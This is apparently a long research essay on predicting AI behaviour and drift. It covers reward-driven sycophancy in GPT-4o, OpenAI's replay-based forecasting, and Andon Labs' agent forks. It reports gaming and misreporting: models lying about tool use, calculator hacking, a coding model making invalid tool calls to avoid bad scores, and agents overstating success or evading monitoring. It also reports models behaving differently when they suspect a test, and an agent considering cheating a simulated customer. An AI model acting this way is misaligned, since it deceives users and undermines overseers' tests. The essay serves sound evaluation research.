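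$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\beta\Delta}$$

When $\beta\Delta = 1$, training would raise a model's rate of agreement from 20 to 40 per cent. A model that never agreed would not change, because it would produce no agreeing replies for training to favour.

When rewards vary within each group, agreement rises if the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher for agreeing replies than for corrections. For gentle training, where $\beta$ is small, this amounts to comparing average rewards. As $\beta$ grows, a few flattering replies with very high scores can outweigh many good corrections. A developer who sees no problem at a small $\beta$ might therefore find one at a larger $\beta$.

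The same formula can make sense of OpenAI's explanation. If a developer adds rewards together, the gap $\Delta$ for the total is the sum of the separate gaps. In the invented example below, the model initially agrees with false beliefs 20 per cent of the time and $\beta$ is 2. The primary reward favours corrections by 1.0, the user-feedback reward favours agreement by 0.7, and a second change favours agreement by 0.5.

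| Training | Total gap | Agreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | −1.0 | 3 per cent |
| With user feedback | −0.3 | 12 per cent |
| With the second change | −0.5 | 8 per cent |
| With both | +0.2 | 27 per cent |

A developer who tested each change alone would see training reduce agreement from 20 per cent both times, and might approve both, even though together they raise it. Their effects simply add up until they outweigh the primary reward, without any special interaction. This makes OpenAI's account plausible, but no one can confirm it unless the company publishes the real gaps.

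The gap comes from the people who rate replies. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but do not test, that it is larger when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that share it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings work this way, while paid raters usually judge other people's conversations.

The researchers did test the rest of the theory on factual questions to which they had added a user's wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies, sycophancy rose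 on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

The fall in sycophancy matters as much as the rise, because correcting the user earned a higher reward on most questions, so stronger training on the same reward could make a model less sycophantic overall. These reward models were also trained on ordinary preference data, so the 30 to 40 per cent figure is weak evidence about a reward built from ChatGPT users' clicks.

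### Where sycophancy enters during training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, and then train it on preferences between replies. A few developers publish the model after each stage, which lets others measure when a behaviour appears. Two late-2026 studies of open models found that much of the models' sycophancy was present before preference training. If user feedback caused the April change, we might instead expect models to become sycophantic mainly during preference training.

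In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three series of models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. After fine-tuning on examples, each model's sycophancy score was already at least 92 per cent of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

Three of those four rises were in OLMo 3, which became more sycophantic on every test. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely reason. For nearly half of OLMo 3's preference data, the developers used one large model to write all the preferred replies and one small model to write all the rejected ones. When a user wrongly objected to a correct answer, the large model gave in 22.5 times as often as the small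 one. OLMo 3 learned to give in more often too, with its rate rising from 12 to 32 per cent.

They also swapped the labels in this part of the data, making the small model's replies the preferred ones. OLMo 3 then gave in only 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent under the original labels. Across 15 training runs with different pairs of models, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained 76 per cent of the variation in the trained model's rate. A developer could use this relationship to make a numerical forecast before training, which few other results in this field allow.

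Hardly any of the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples had a user correcting a fact, and in those the model was right to comply. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. KTO, which the experiment with simulated users used, transferred the behaviour as strongly as the original method. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down data work the same way, a company could delete every openly flattering conversation from its feedback and still train a more sycophantic model.

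The two studies give very different figures for the same OLMo 3 preference stage. Yang and colleagues measured a rise from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent on their closest test, in which a user challenges a correct answer with increasingly elaborate arguments. This rise is only about a ninth as large as the other study's on the log-odds scale, which allows for the high starting level, so the starting level doesn't explain the difference. The questions and objections also differed between the tests, so a laboratory could report a large or a negligible effect of the same training depending on which test it used.

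Yang and colleagues also traced sycophancy to particular training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing, and measured how strongly each dataset activated it. The four highest-scoring datasets in every series were fine-tuning datasets, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples. But scoring examples one at a time could easily miss the kind of signal Blank and colleagues found, which appears only in the contrast between preferred and rejected replies. Other models that had been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples, so human preferences may still have had an indirect influence.

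Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, separated two behaviours that other studies combine. Base models already move towards an answer the user suggests in the question. They mostly keep their answer when a user merely objects to it afterwards, but every later version gives in more often than the base model. Tülu 3 gave in most often right after fine-tuning on examples, and preference training then reduced the rate. OLMo 2 gave in more often after every stage.

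They also explain why counting changed answers can mislead. Let the gap be the model's lead for its own answer over the user's, measured in log-odds, and the push the amount by which the user's claim reduces that lead. The model switches to the user's answer only if

$$\text{push} \geq \text{gap}$$

If an update doubles the gap but doesn't change the push, the model will switch less often even though it gives the user's opinion as much weight as before. Post-training made the typical gap 2 to 20 times as large, so a developer who counted only switches might conclude that it had made the model less sycophantic.

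None of this rules out OpenAI's explanation, because GPT-4o could have learned most of its sycophancy from examples and still have become noticeably more sycophantic when OpenAI changed its rewards between March and April. These studies mostly measure how sycophancy accumulates over all of training, while reproducing the April update means explaining the difference between two versions of one model. The studies do show that a laboratory needs to start from a model that has already been through the earlier stages of training.

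### Other possible causes

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions adjustments meant to make the model's personality "more intuitive and effective". A change in personality could increase sycophancy without any user feedback. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11.0 points when the user stated a belief. An experiment that changes the tone and adds a feedback reward at the same time couldn't separate their effects.

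The wording of an automatic judge's instructions can have a similar but smaller effect. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on scores from a language model judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, they used one set of instructions that emphasised the value and another that emphasised its opposite. Some instructions openly rewarded agreement, such as those for supportiveness, which favoured replies that "validate their views".

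| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge emphasised the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points |
| 250 | 1.07 points |
| 500 | 1.66 points |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points |

A straight line through the results at 250 and 500 steps predicts 2.84 points at 1,000, so the effect showed no sign of levelling off. An experiment stopped at 250 steps would have found about a third of it. Even at 1,000 steps, the models with emphasised values agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 37.9 per cent for a neutral judge, a difference few users would notice. The researchers had also searched 3,602 values for ones likely to cause this problem. When they chose 20 at random, the effect went in both directions.

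Memory had a larger effect in the same study. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o, a one-paragraph profile of the fictional user just before the user's question. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. Jain and colleagues also found that memory profiles increased sycophancy in some models.

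The effect shrank to 3.9 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated technical conversation separated the profile from the question. A reproduction of the April update would therefore have to put memories in the same place as ChatGPT did, but OpenAI's reports don't describe where that was. The study also tested training and memory separately, so we don't know whether a model trained on user feedback is more easily swayed by a profile.

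### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has published the closest experiment with real feedback. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can react to a message with a heart, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million messages to predict these hearts. They then added it to the helpfulness and safety rewards for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

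This is the same basic change that OpenAI made, and Meta also tested the results on real users. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7 per cent |
| 0.1 | +9.7 per cent | −4 per cent | 2.0 per cent |
| 0.3 | +28 per cent | −16 per cent | 2.8 per cent |

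Approval rose, most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also learned to say goodbye when users weren't leaving, because people often give a heart at the end of a conversation. One user typed gibberish several times and got a warm farewell each time.

Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so the experiment can't confirm the direction of the April change. A more cheerful model doesn't necessarily flatter people more. Meta's usual tests also worked better than OpenAI's, since the helpfulness score fell before any user saw the new versions. The score fell even though hearts and helpfulness had generally correlated, so a developer can't assume that a reward is safe to train on just because it correlates with helpfulness.

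The farewells are nearly the opposite of what happened at OpenAI, whose testers found the April version too eager to keep conversations going. Both companies rewarded approval, but heart reactions and thumbs ratings measure different kinds of approval. A laboratory that used heart reactions to predict the effect of thumbs ratings could predict a model's general warmth correctly but still get its habits wrong.

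Meta's smaller increase, 9.7 per cent, is less certain than the larger one. Its 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 18.7 per cent, and the true interval is probably wider because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, while some users send many. Across ten earlier versions, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, so laboratories can apparently predict approval quite well. But the April update was also popular in its A/B test, so predicting approval better would not have stopped it.

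Live feedback has also produced documented changes in coding tools. Cursor's Tab model suggests code while a programmer types, and the company retrains it every one and a half to two hours on which suggestions people accept. Cursor reports that one new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, with a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. If programmers typed as much as before, they accepted only about 1 per cent more suggestions in total. The model had mainly learned when not to make a suggestion, as Cursor intended.

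Cursor's coding model Composer learned some behaviors the company didn't want. It avoided risky edits by asking questions, and it also learned to avoid bad scores by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This worked because Jackson and colleagues had been discarding any example that contained an invalid call. The team stopped it by counting such calls as failures. The invalid calls resulted from a flaw in how Cursor processed the data, not from what users liked, so a simulation with perfectly realistic users would not have reproduced them unless it also copied the rule for discarding examples.

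### How close the experiments come

| Study | Direction | Rising approval | Tests that miss it | Interacting causes | Size and speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Matches, with simulated users | Partly built in | Matches loosely | Feedback against safety data only | Large, within a few rounds |
| Shapira and colleagues | Depends on the question | Reward models only | Not tested | Possible in theory | No estimate for thumbs |
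| Yang and colleagues | Mixed at the preference stage | Not measured | Not tested | Not tested | 4.2 points where it rises |
| Blank and colleagues | Matches in OLMo 3, not in the original Tülu 3 | Not measured | Data looks harmless | Not tested | 20 points in one stage |
| Yao and colleagues | Differs between models | Not measured | Counting switches can mislead | Not tested | Differs between models |
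| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Matches for selected values | Not measured | Not tested | Judge and memory tested separately | 3 points in 1,000 steps |
| Han and colleagues | Sycophancy not measured | Matches, with real users | Helpfulness test caught a loss | Feedback added to other rewards | Clear change in tone in one update |

None of these experiments trains a model on real users' clicks and then measures sycophancy. The 2024 study measures sycophancy but uses simulated users. Meta's study uses real users, so Meta could fill the gap with little extra work by running an existing sycophancy test on its three models.

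The studies of training stages score poorly partly because they were designed to answer a different question. Their most useful result for the April episode is that preference training can raise sycophancy a lot, a little or not at all, depending on the data. An experiment with one model and one dataset could produce any of these results.

### What can be tested without OpenAI's data

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the training behind the April update. The company hasn't released the user feedback data, GPT-4o's weights or how it weighted the reward signals, and the update was public for only a few days. OpenAI also planned to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If an open model didn't become sycophantic in a similar experiment, that would prove little about GPT-4o, because differences in data, size or rewards might explain the result.

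Outsiders can still test whether the proposed causes produce sycophancy. One experiment could take an open model that has already learned from examples and train it in 12 combinations, using each of Meta's three weights on user feedback, with and without memory profiles, and with and without newer data. If OpenAI is right about the causes, sycophancy should rise most clearly when they are combined. If user feedback alone raises it just as much, feedback is probably enough to explain the episode.

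Three repeats of each combination would take 36 training runs. One round of Meta's training used 256 GPUs for one to two days, so 36 runs at that scale would need about 220,000 to 440,000 GPU-hours. A university would have to use a smaller model and then check a few combinations on a larger one.

Researchers could also test whether people who write a question reward agreement more than other raters do. Existing data are mixed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at false claims about moral or personal matters. In Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own questions, preferred replies were more often the more agreeable ones, by 23 percentage points. The margin was 3 points in a dataset from paid workers who imagined they had written the question, and −2 points in another designed to capture diverse values. Across all claims, however, the paid workers favoured agreement slightly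 more than Arena users did. A better test would show the same replies to the person who asked and to strangers.

The choice among candidate models should be tested in a separate experiment. A laboratory could train five versions of a model without user feedback, let people try them, and check whether the most popular version is also the most sycophantic. If it is, removing thumbs-up clicks from the reward would not be enough to prevent a repeat of the April 2025 episode.

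OpenAI could settle how much sycophancy changed without releasing any private data. It says it has been adding sycophancy tests to its release process since the rollback. If it still has the March and April versions and the updates before them, it could run those tests on each one and publish the rates. If OpenAI also disclosed which rewards it had changed each time, laboratories could try to predict the rates for the uneventful updates as well as the one it rolled back.

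## Replaying and forking real histories

OpenAI has already made numerical forecasts for models newer than GPT-4o. Its method, Deployment Simulation, replays real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and counts how often that model misbehaves. Andon Labs copies whole agents, with their histories, and continues them in a simulated version of their shop or radio station. Both methods replace some of the invented material in a laboratory experiment with real records, which avoids some of the errors that simulated users introduce. It is still unclear how far past the end of those records either method can reliably continue.

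### How Deployment Simulation works

Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest.
2. **Regenerate.** The new model writes the next reply.
3. **Audit.** An automated search looks through the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
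4. **Grade and freeze.** A grader model, GPT-5 Thinking, labels each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label becomes the forecast, and the researchers stop changing the grader's instructions.
5. **Compare.** After the release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out conversations with attached files and everything from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the main results are about a chat assistant. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 are kinds of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the rest are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

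The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The clearest success was forecasting how often a model would lie about tools. The rate tripled with the new model, and the forecast was within 5 per cent of the real figure. Nobody had to write a test for this behaviour, because the ordinary conversations already contained enough situations in which a model might lie about a tool.

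### How good the forecasts were

When a behaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older method, which tests models on prompts that have caused trouble before, got it right in 7. The 13 cases come from three releases and cover only disallowed content, because the older method has no prompts for dishonesty.

Three of the older method's six misses were for extremism. None of the models produced any extremist content on those prompts, so the method predicted no change and scored zero each time. This is a real weakness of the older method, but the same weakness accounts for all three misses. Without the extremism cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10, which could easily be luck.

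The forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of behaviours and releases. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and any forecast that gets their usual order roughly right will correlate strongly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change baseline, which repeats GPT-5.2's rates. The typical error was about the same for both, a factor of roughly 1.5.

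The simulation did not beat the baseline on average log score (p = 0.66), and a few common behaviours determined the result. Compared with the baseline, the simulation did best at predicting lying about tools and worst at predicting fabricated facts, where it predicted a large fall but the rate rose. Excluding fabricated facts alone would have given the simulation the better average.

The simulation came closer than the no-change baseline on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but on only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in the simulation, which hurts most when a behaviour's rate stays about the same. A compressed drift experiment would probably have the same problem, since most of an agent's behaviours stay the same in most months.

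OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that happen less than once in 200,000 messages. The company nevertheless uses it regularly, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT during the period they studied. When they later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found the behaviour, so the audit would have given warning before the real release. This is limited evidence that the audit would find other new behaviours, because it rests on a single case and calculator hacking was fairly common.

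For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear. The behavior instead became three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, compared with about three for the no-change baseline.

To find out what went wrong, the researchers ran the simulation again after the release, this time with conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment. Let $r(A \to B)$ be the rate when model $A$ answers conversations from model $B$'s deployment, and $r(A)$ the real rate for model $A$. The error of the forecast then splits into two factors:

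$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{inputs}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment}}$$

The inputs factor differs from 1 if people asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2. The environment factor differs from 1 if the same model behaves differently in the simulation and in the real product, given the same kind of conversations. The two can cancel out. If old conversations halve a rate and unrealistic tools double it, the forecast will be exactly right despite both errors.

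Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their replays ran through different software from the real ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since corrected.

The same check would suit a compressed drift experiment. Before simulating an agent's next six months, a laboratory could simulate the past week and compare the agent's simulated behavior with its real behavior. If the rates differ by a factor of 21 for that week, there is little point in simulating the next six months.

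### Changes within one deployment

Williams and colleagues also compared weekly rates of misbehaviour within each release. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, but for the behaviours with the largest variation, the difference between models was greater.

This could look like drift, but changes to the system prompt and other settings could explain it too. People also ask for different things in August and November. Some of the variation must be chance, because weekly counts are small. If the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5 were spread evenly over its 14 weeks, a behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would turn up only once or twice a week.

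Replays could separate some of these causes. A researcher could take user messages from each week and have one fixed model answer them all under the same system prompt. If the rates still varied from week to week, the users' requests would be the reason. Any further variation in the real record would have to come from the settings, chance or a change in the system itself.

Forecasts should use the latest conversations available. The researchers drew their conversations from a long period to allow for seasonal changes, but now think recent ones might have been better.

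### The public-data version

Only OpenAI can replay private ChatGPT conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats.

They regenerated the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations with five newer OpenAI models. The resulting rates were usually the right order of magnitude, and 95 per cent were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of three GPT-5 models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64 per cent of cases, which is not much better than guessing.

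In replayed WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as in real use, although the original conversations were with much older models. A replay can evidently bring out a new model's habits even when the text contains no examples of them. But this success wasn't typical. Errors for the six behaviours most connected with agents' work, including calculator hacking and lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as for the others.

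Outsiders also lack access to a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for dishonest behaviours rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, since it is hard to tell that a model hid its doubts without seeing its reasoning.

WildChat is a poor basis for studying drift because its conversations are short. In two thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote at most two messages, and 3 per cent of the conversations contain only a greeting. Longer agent records are starting to appear. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from the public dataset SWE-chat. Severe cases of overstating success and of evading monitoring each appeared in around 2 per cent of sessions. At that rate, a few thousand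 replayed sessions would contain enough cases to compare with the real ones, provided researchers could rebuild what the agents' tools did.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent that uses tools is much harder to replay than a chat. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls for one request, each depending on files, websites and earlier commands. The files may have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict.

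OpenAI's answer is to have another language model play the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

- the original session, so that a command the old agent also ran can return the same result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run many commands
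- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. This judge was wrong 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5 per cent of the time when it had all four, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The simulator and the judge were both based on GPT-5.4, however, and a stronger judge might still find differences.

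The researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misalignment roughly matched the real ones. Part of this match comes from the method, because a model that repeats its own earlier commands gets its own earlier results back. Forecasting GPT-5.5's behavior is a harder test. The researchers expected it to misbehave more in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare their forecasts with what GPT-5.5 went on to do.

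The original session becomes less useful as the new agent departs further from it, which is a serious limit for an experiment meant to measure how far an agent will drift. The session can also bias the result. Suppose a laboratory forks a shop agent from March and lets the simulator read the real emails from April. A customer's complaint in April may have been a response to something the real agent did, and sending it to the copy would push the copy towards the same outcome. The simulator can safely use the weather, the news and wholesale prices, since the agent didn't cause them, but not the replies of people reacting to the agent.

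### Why one-reply forecasts don't test drift

OpenAI's forecasts all concern what happens when one model replaces another, so even if every forecast were correct, they would not test drift within a single agent.

The method also stops after one reply, whereas drift usually needs the agent's replies to influence what it does later. In a replay, the earlier replies in the conversation come from the old model. Suppose a new model flatters the user 5 per cent of the time after a plain reply and 60 per cent of the time after a flattering one, and the old model flattered in 2 per cent of its replies. Replaying the old conversations gives a forecast of 6.1 per cent. But once the new model is in use, it follows its own replies, and its rate settles where

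$$p = 0.6\,p + 0.05\,(1-p)$$

which gives 11.1 per cent, nearly twice the forecast. The numbers are invented, but Mehta and colleagues found an influence of this kind in the delusion logs, where a chatbot's own earlier replies roughly tripled the odds of another delusional one.

OpenAI tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. This kind of feedback is therefore probably weak for OpenAI's 20 behaviours in ordinary conversations, but we can infer little from that result about an agent that rereads its own notes for months.

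Replays can still help us study drift if the model stays the same and the history changes, as in the comparison of an assistant's January and March memories. This measures how the accumulated history has affected the assistant's behavior so far. It can't forecast the seventh month, because the record doesn't cover it and a person or program would have to simulate how the world responds.

### Andon Labs' forks

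According to Petersson, Andon Labs forks a working agent by copying its surroundings and history. A simulation then supplies the messages and events that follow.

Andon Labs developed the method because its real businesses produce incidents that nobody can repeat. A listener once asked the Gemini radio station for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and the agent played it. One incident shows that this can happen but gives almost no idea how often. So the company copied the station, recreated the request and ran it 25 times with each of four models.

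| Model | Runs in which it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | More than 90 per cent |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | None |

In some runs, Gemini's reasoning included the song's history and the need for care, but Gemini still played the song. Scoring the reasoning instead of the action would have counted those runs as safe.

The 25 runs show clear differences between the models but give only rough estimates of their rates. A model that refused every time could still have a true rate of playing the song of up to about 11 per cent. If Gemini played it in 13 of 25 runs, its true rate could be anywhere from 31 to 72 per cent. The result is consistent with the real incident, but almost any rate above zero would be. Andon Labs also chose to replay this moment because something had gone wrong there.

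The other three models also started from a history a Gemini agent had created. If Claude had run the station from the start, the station would have had different notes and perhaps different listeners, so the experiment compares how models act in Gemini's place.

These runs don't measure drift yet, because they all started from the same moment. The same tool could measure it with little change if Andon Labs copied a station as it was in its first, second and fifth months and compared how often one model complied. It would need about 39 runs at each date for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 20 to 50 per cent, not much more than the 25 it has already done.

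### Evaluation awareness

Compressed runs depend on the agent behaving as if the simulation were real. In a fully simulated Vending-Bench run, a Claude Fable model considered not refunding a customer for a faulty item because the customer was simulated and nobody would be hurt. Someone who read only the accounts might conclude that the model cheats customers. They could just as easily overrate a model that behaves well because it thinks somebody is checking.

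Williams and colleagues measured how easily different tests can be recognised as tests. GPT-5.2 produced the transcripts, and a separate copy of it was asked whether each one came from a test. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for mentions of being tested for alignment and for any thoughts about how someone was overseeing or judging it.

| Transcripts | Labelled as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
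|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4 per cent | 0.018 per cent | 0.12 per cent |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1 per cent | 0.007 per cent | 0.08 per cent |
| Tests for scheming | 100 per cent | 26.8 per cent | 62 per cent |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100 per cent | 1.2 per cent | 76 per cent |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A simulation should therefore aim to arouse as much suspicion as real use does, which may not be zero.

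The replays probably did well because their text was real and because they ended after one reply. A compressed run with hundreds of invented messages has neither advantage.

Making a simulation more realistic helps up to a point. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studies Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation to test another. Giving Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate at which a judge mistook its coding tests for real sessions from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent. But in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, real materials made almost no difference at first. Rewriting the scenario raised the figure to 15 per cent, and adding the materials then raised it to 19.3 per cent. The judge was also suspicious of real harmful conversations. Some of the situations that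 drift researchers care about most may look like tests however carefully someone builds them.

The more realistic coding tests didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated, so a model that can recognise a test doesn't always behave differently in one. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its behaviour substantially. A false description moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one.

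If this holds for compressed runs, asking an agent whether it suspects a simulation isn't enough. An agent that thinks a shop simulation measures profit may bargain more dishonestly than one that thinks it measures honesty, even if both are equally sure the shop is fake.

Newer models may differ. In peralice's test, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated far less when an added sentence mentioned a benchmark, but Fable 5.1's cheating rate only fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The sentence also said that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", which hints at its purpose, so the result may fit with Hsu and Arnesen's. In any case, a laboratory can't measure the effect of awareness on one model and use it to correct the results of the next.

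Models' awareness that they are being tested is a growing problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. Anthropic's audits looked inside the same model for signs that awareness of a test had also shaped a choice, and found them in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

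Researchers may soon be unable to detect suspicion by reading a model's written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

### How long a fork stays realistic

A fork starts with a real history, which should make it harder for the model to recognise than an ordinary simulation. Petersson says the model cannot detect any change during "the first few" turns. He gave no figure for later turns.

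Petersson demonstrated the method on stage by copying the agents that run Andon Labs' San Francisco store and asking whether they thought they were in a simulation. One replied that it was running a very real store. He took this as a sign that it suspected nothing, but an agent that did suspect a test might give the same answer. He also asked only one question, soon after the copy began.

Small chances of discovery add up. Suppose each simulated turn has a 1 per cent chance of containing a mistake that gives the simulation away, such as a supplier who forgets last week's order. The chance that an agent still suspects nothing after $n$ turns is

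$$0.99^n$$

Half of the copies would notice within 69 turns and 95 per cent within 299. The agent that manages the Stockholm café wakes about 48 times a day. If it takes one turn each time, half of its copies would notice within a day and a half. DJ Gemini made roughly 4,600 announcements before its catchphrase appeared. For half of its copies to get that far without noticing, the chance of a mistake would have to be about 1 in 6,600 per announcement.

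Real mistakes wouldn't be so evenly spread, and an agent might overlook many of them. But memory makes the problem worse, because once an agent writes in its notes that its customers seem fake, every later session can start from that belief. Its behaviour might then change gradually and permanently, as in real drift. A laboratory that recorded the change without tracking the agent's suspicions could report the effect of its own simulation as a forecast.

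A copy can also stop being realistic without the agent noticing. Simulated customers may buy slightly too much or complain slightly too little, and after a month the copy's business will be different from the original's. A forked radio station has no news to talk about once it passes today's date.

Both problems can be measured because the original agent keeps working after the copy is made. Researchers could show a judge model stretches of the copy's log beside equally long stretches of the original's, starting one, ten, a hundred and a thousand turns after the fork, and ask it which log is the copy's. The judge should do no better than chance at first, and the copy would count as believable until the judge starts to do better. Comparing sales, messages and complaints over the same stretches would show how long the copy remains accurate, which may be a shorter time.

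If that limit turns out to be a few days, laboratories could make a new copy every week from the latest real history. Each copy would be realistic, but together they would give only short forecasts. Forecasting the sixth month from the first would still require a simulation that works for five months on its own.

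## How a full validation study would be run

DJ Gemini's record is long enough to test a simulation that has to run for months on its own. The radio agent used one model, Gemini 3 Flash, for 133 days from 17 December 2025 to 28 April 2026, and by February nearly all its broadcasts followed one template. The proposed study, which nobody has run, would test whether a laboratory with the station's records only up to 30 December could have predicted the next 17 weeks.

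### Choosing what to predict

Before starting any run, the laboratory would fix three outcomes and the code that calculates them.

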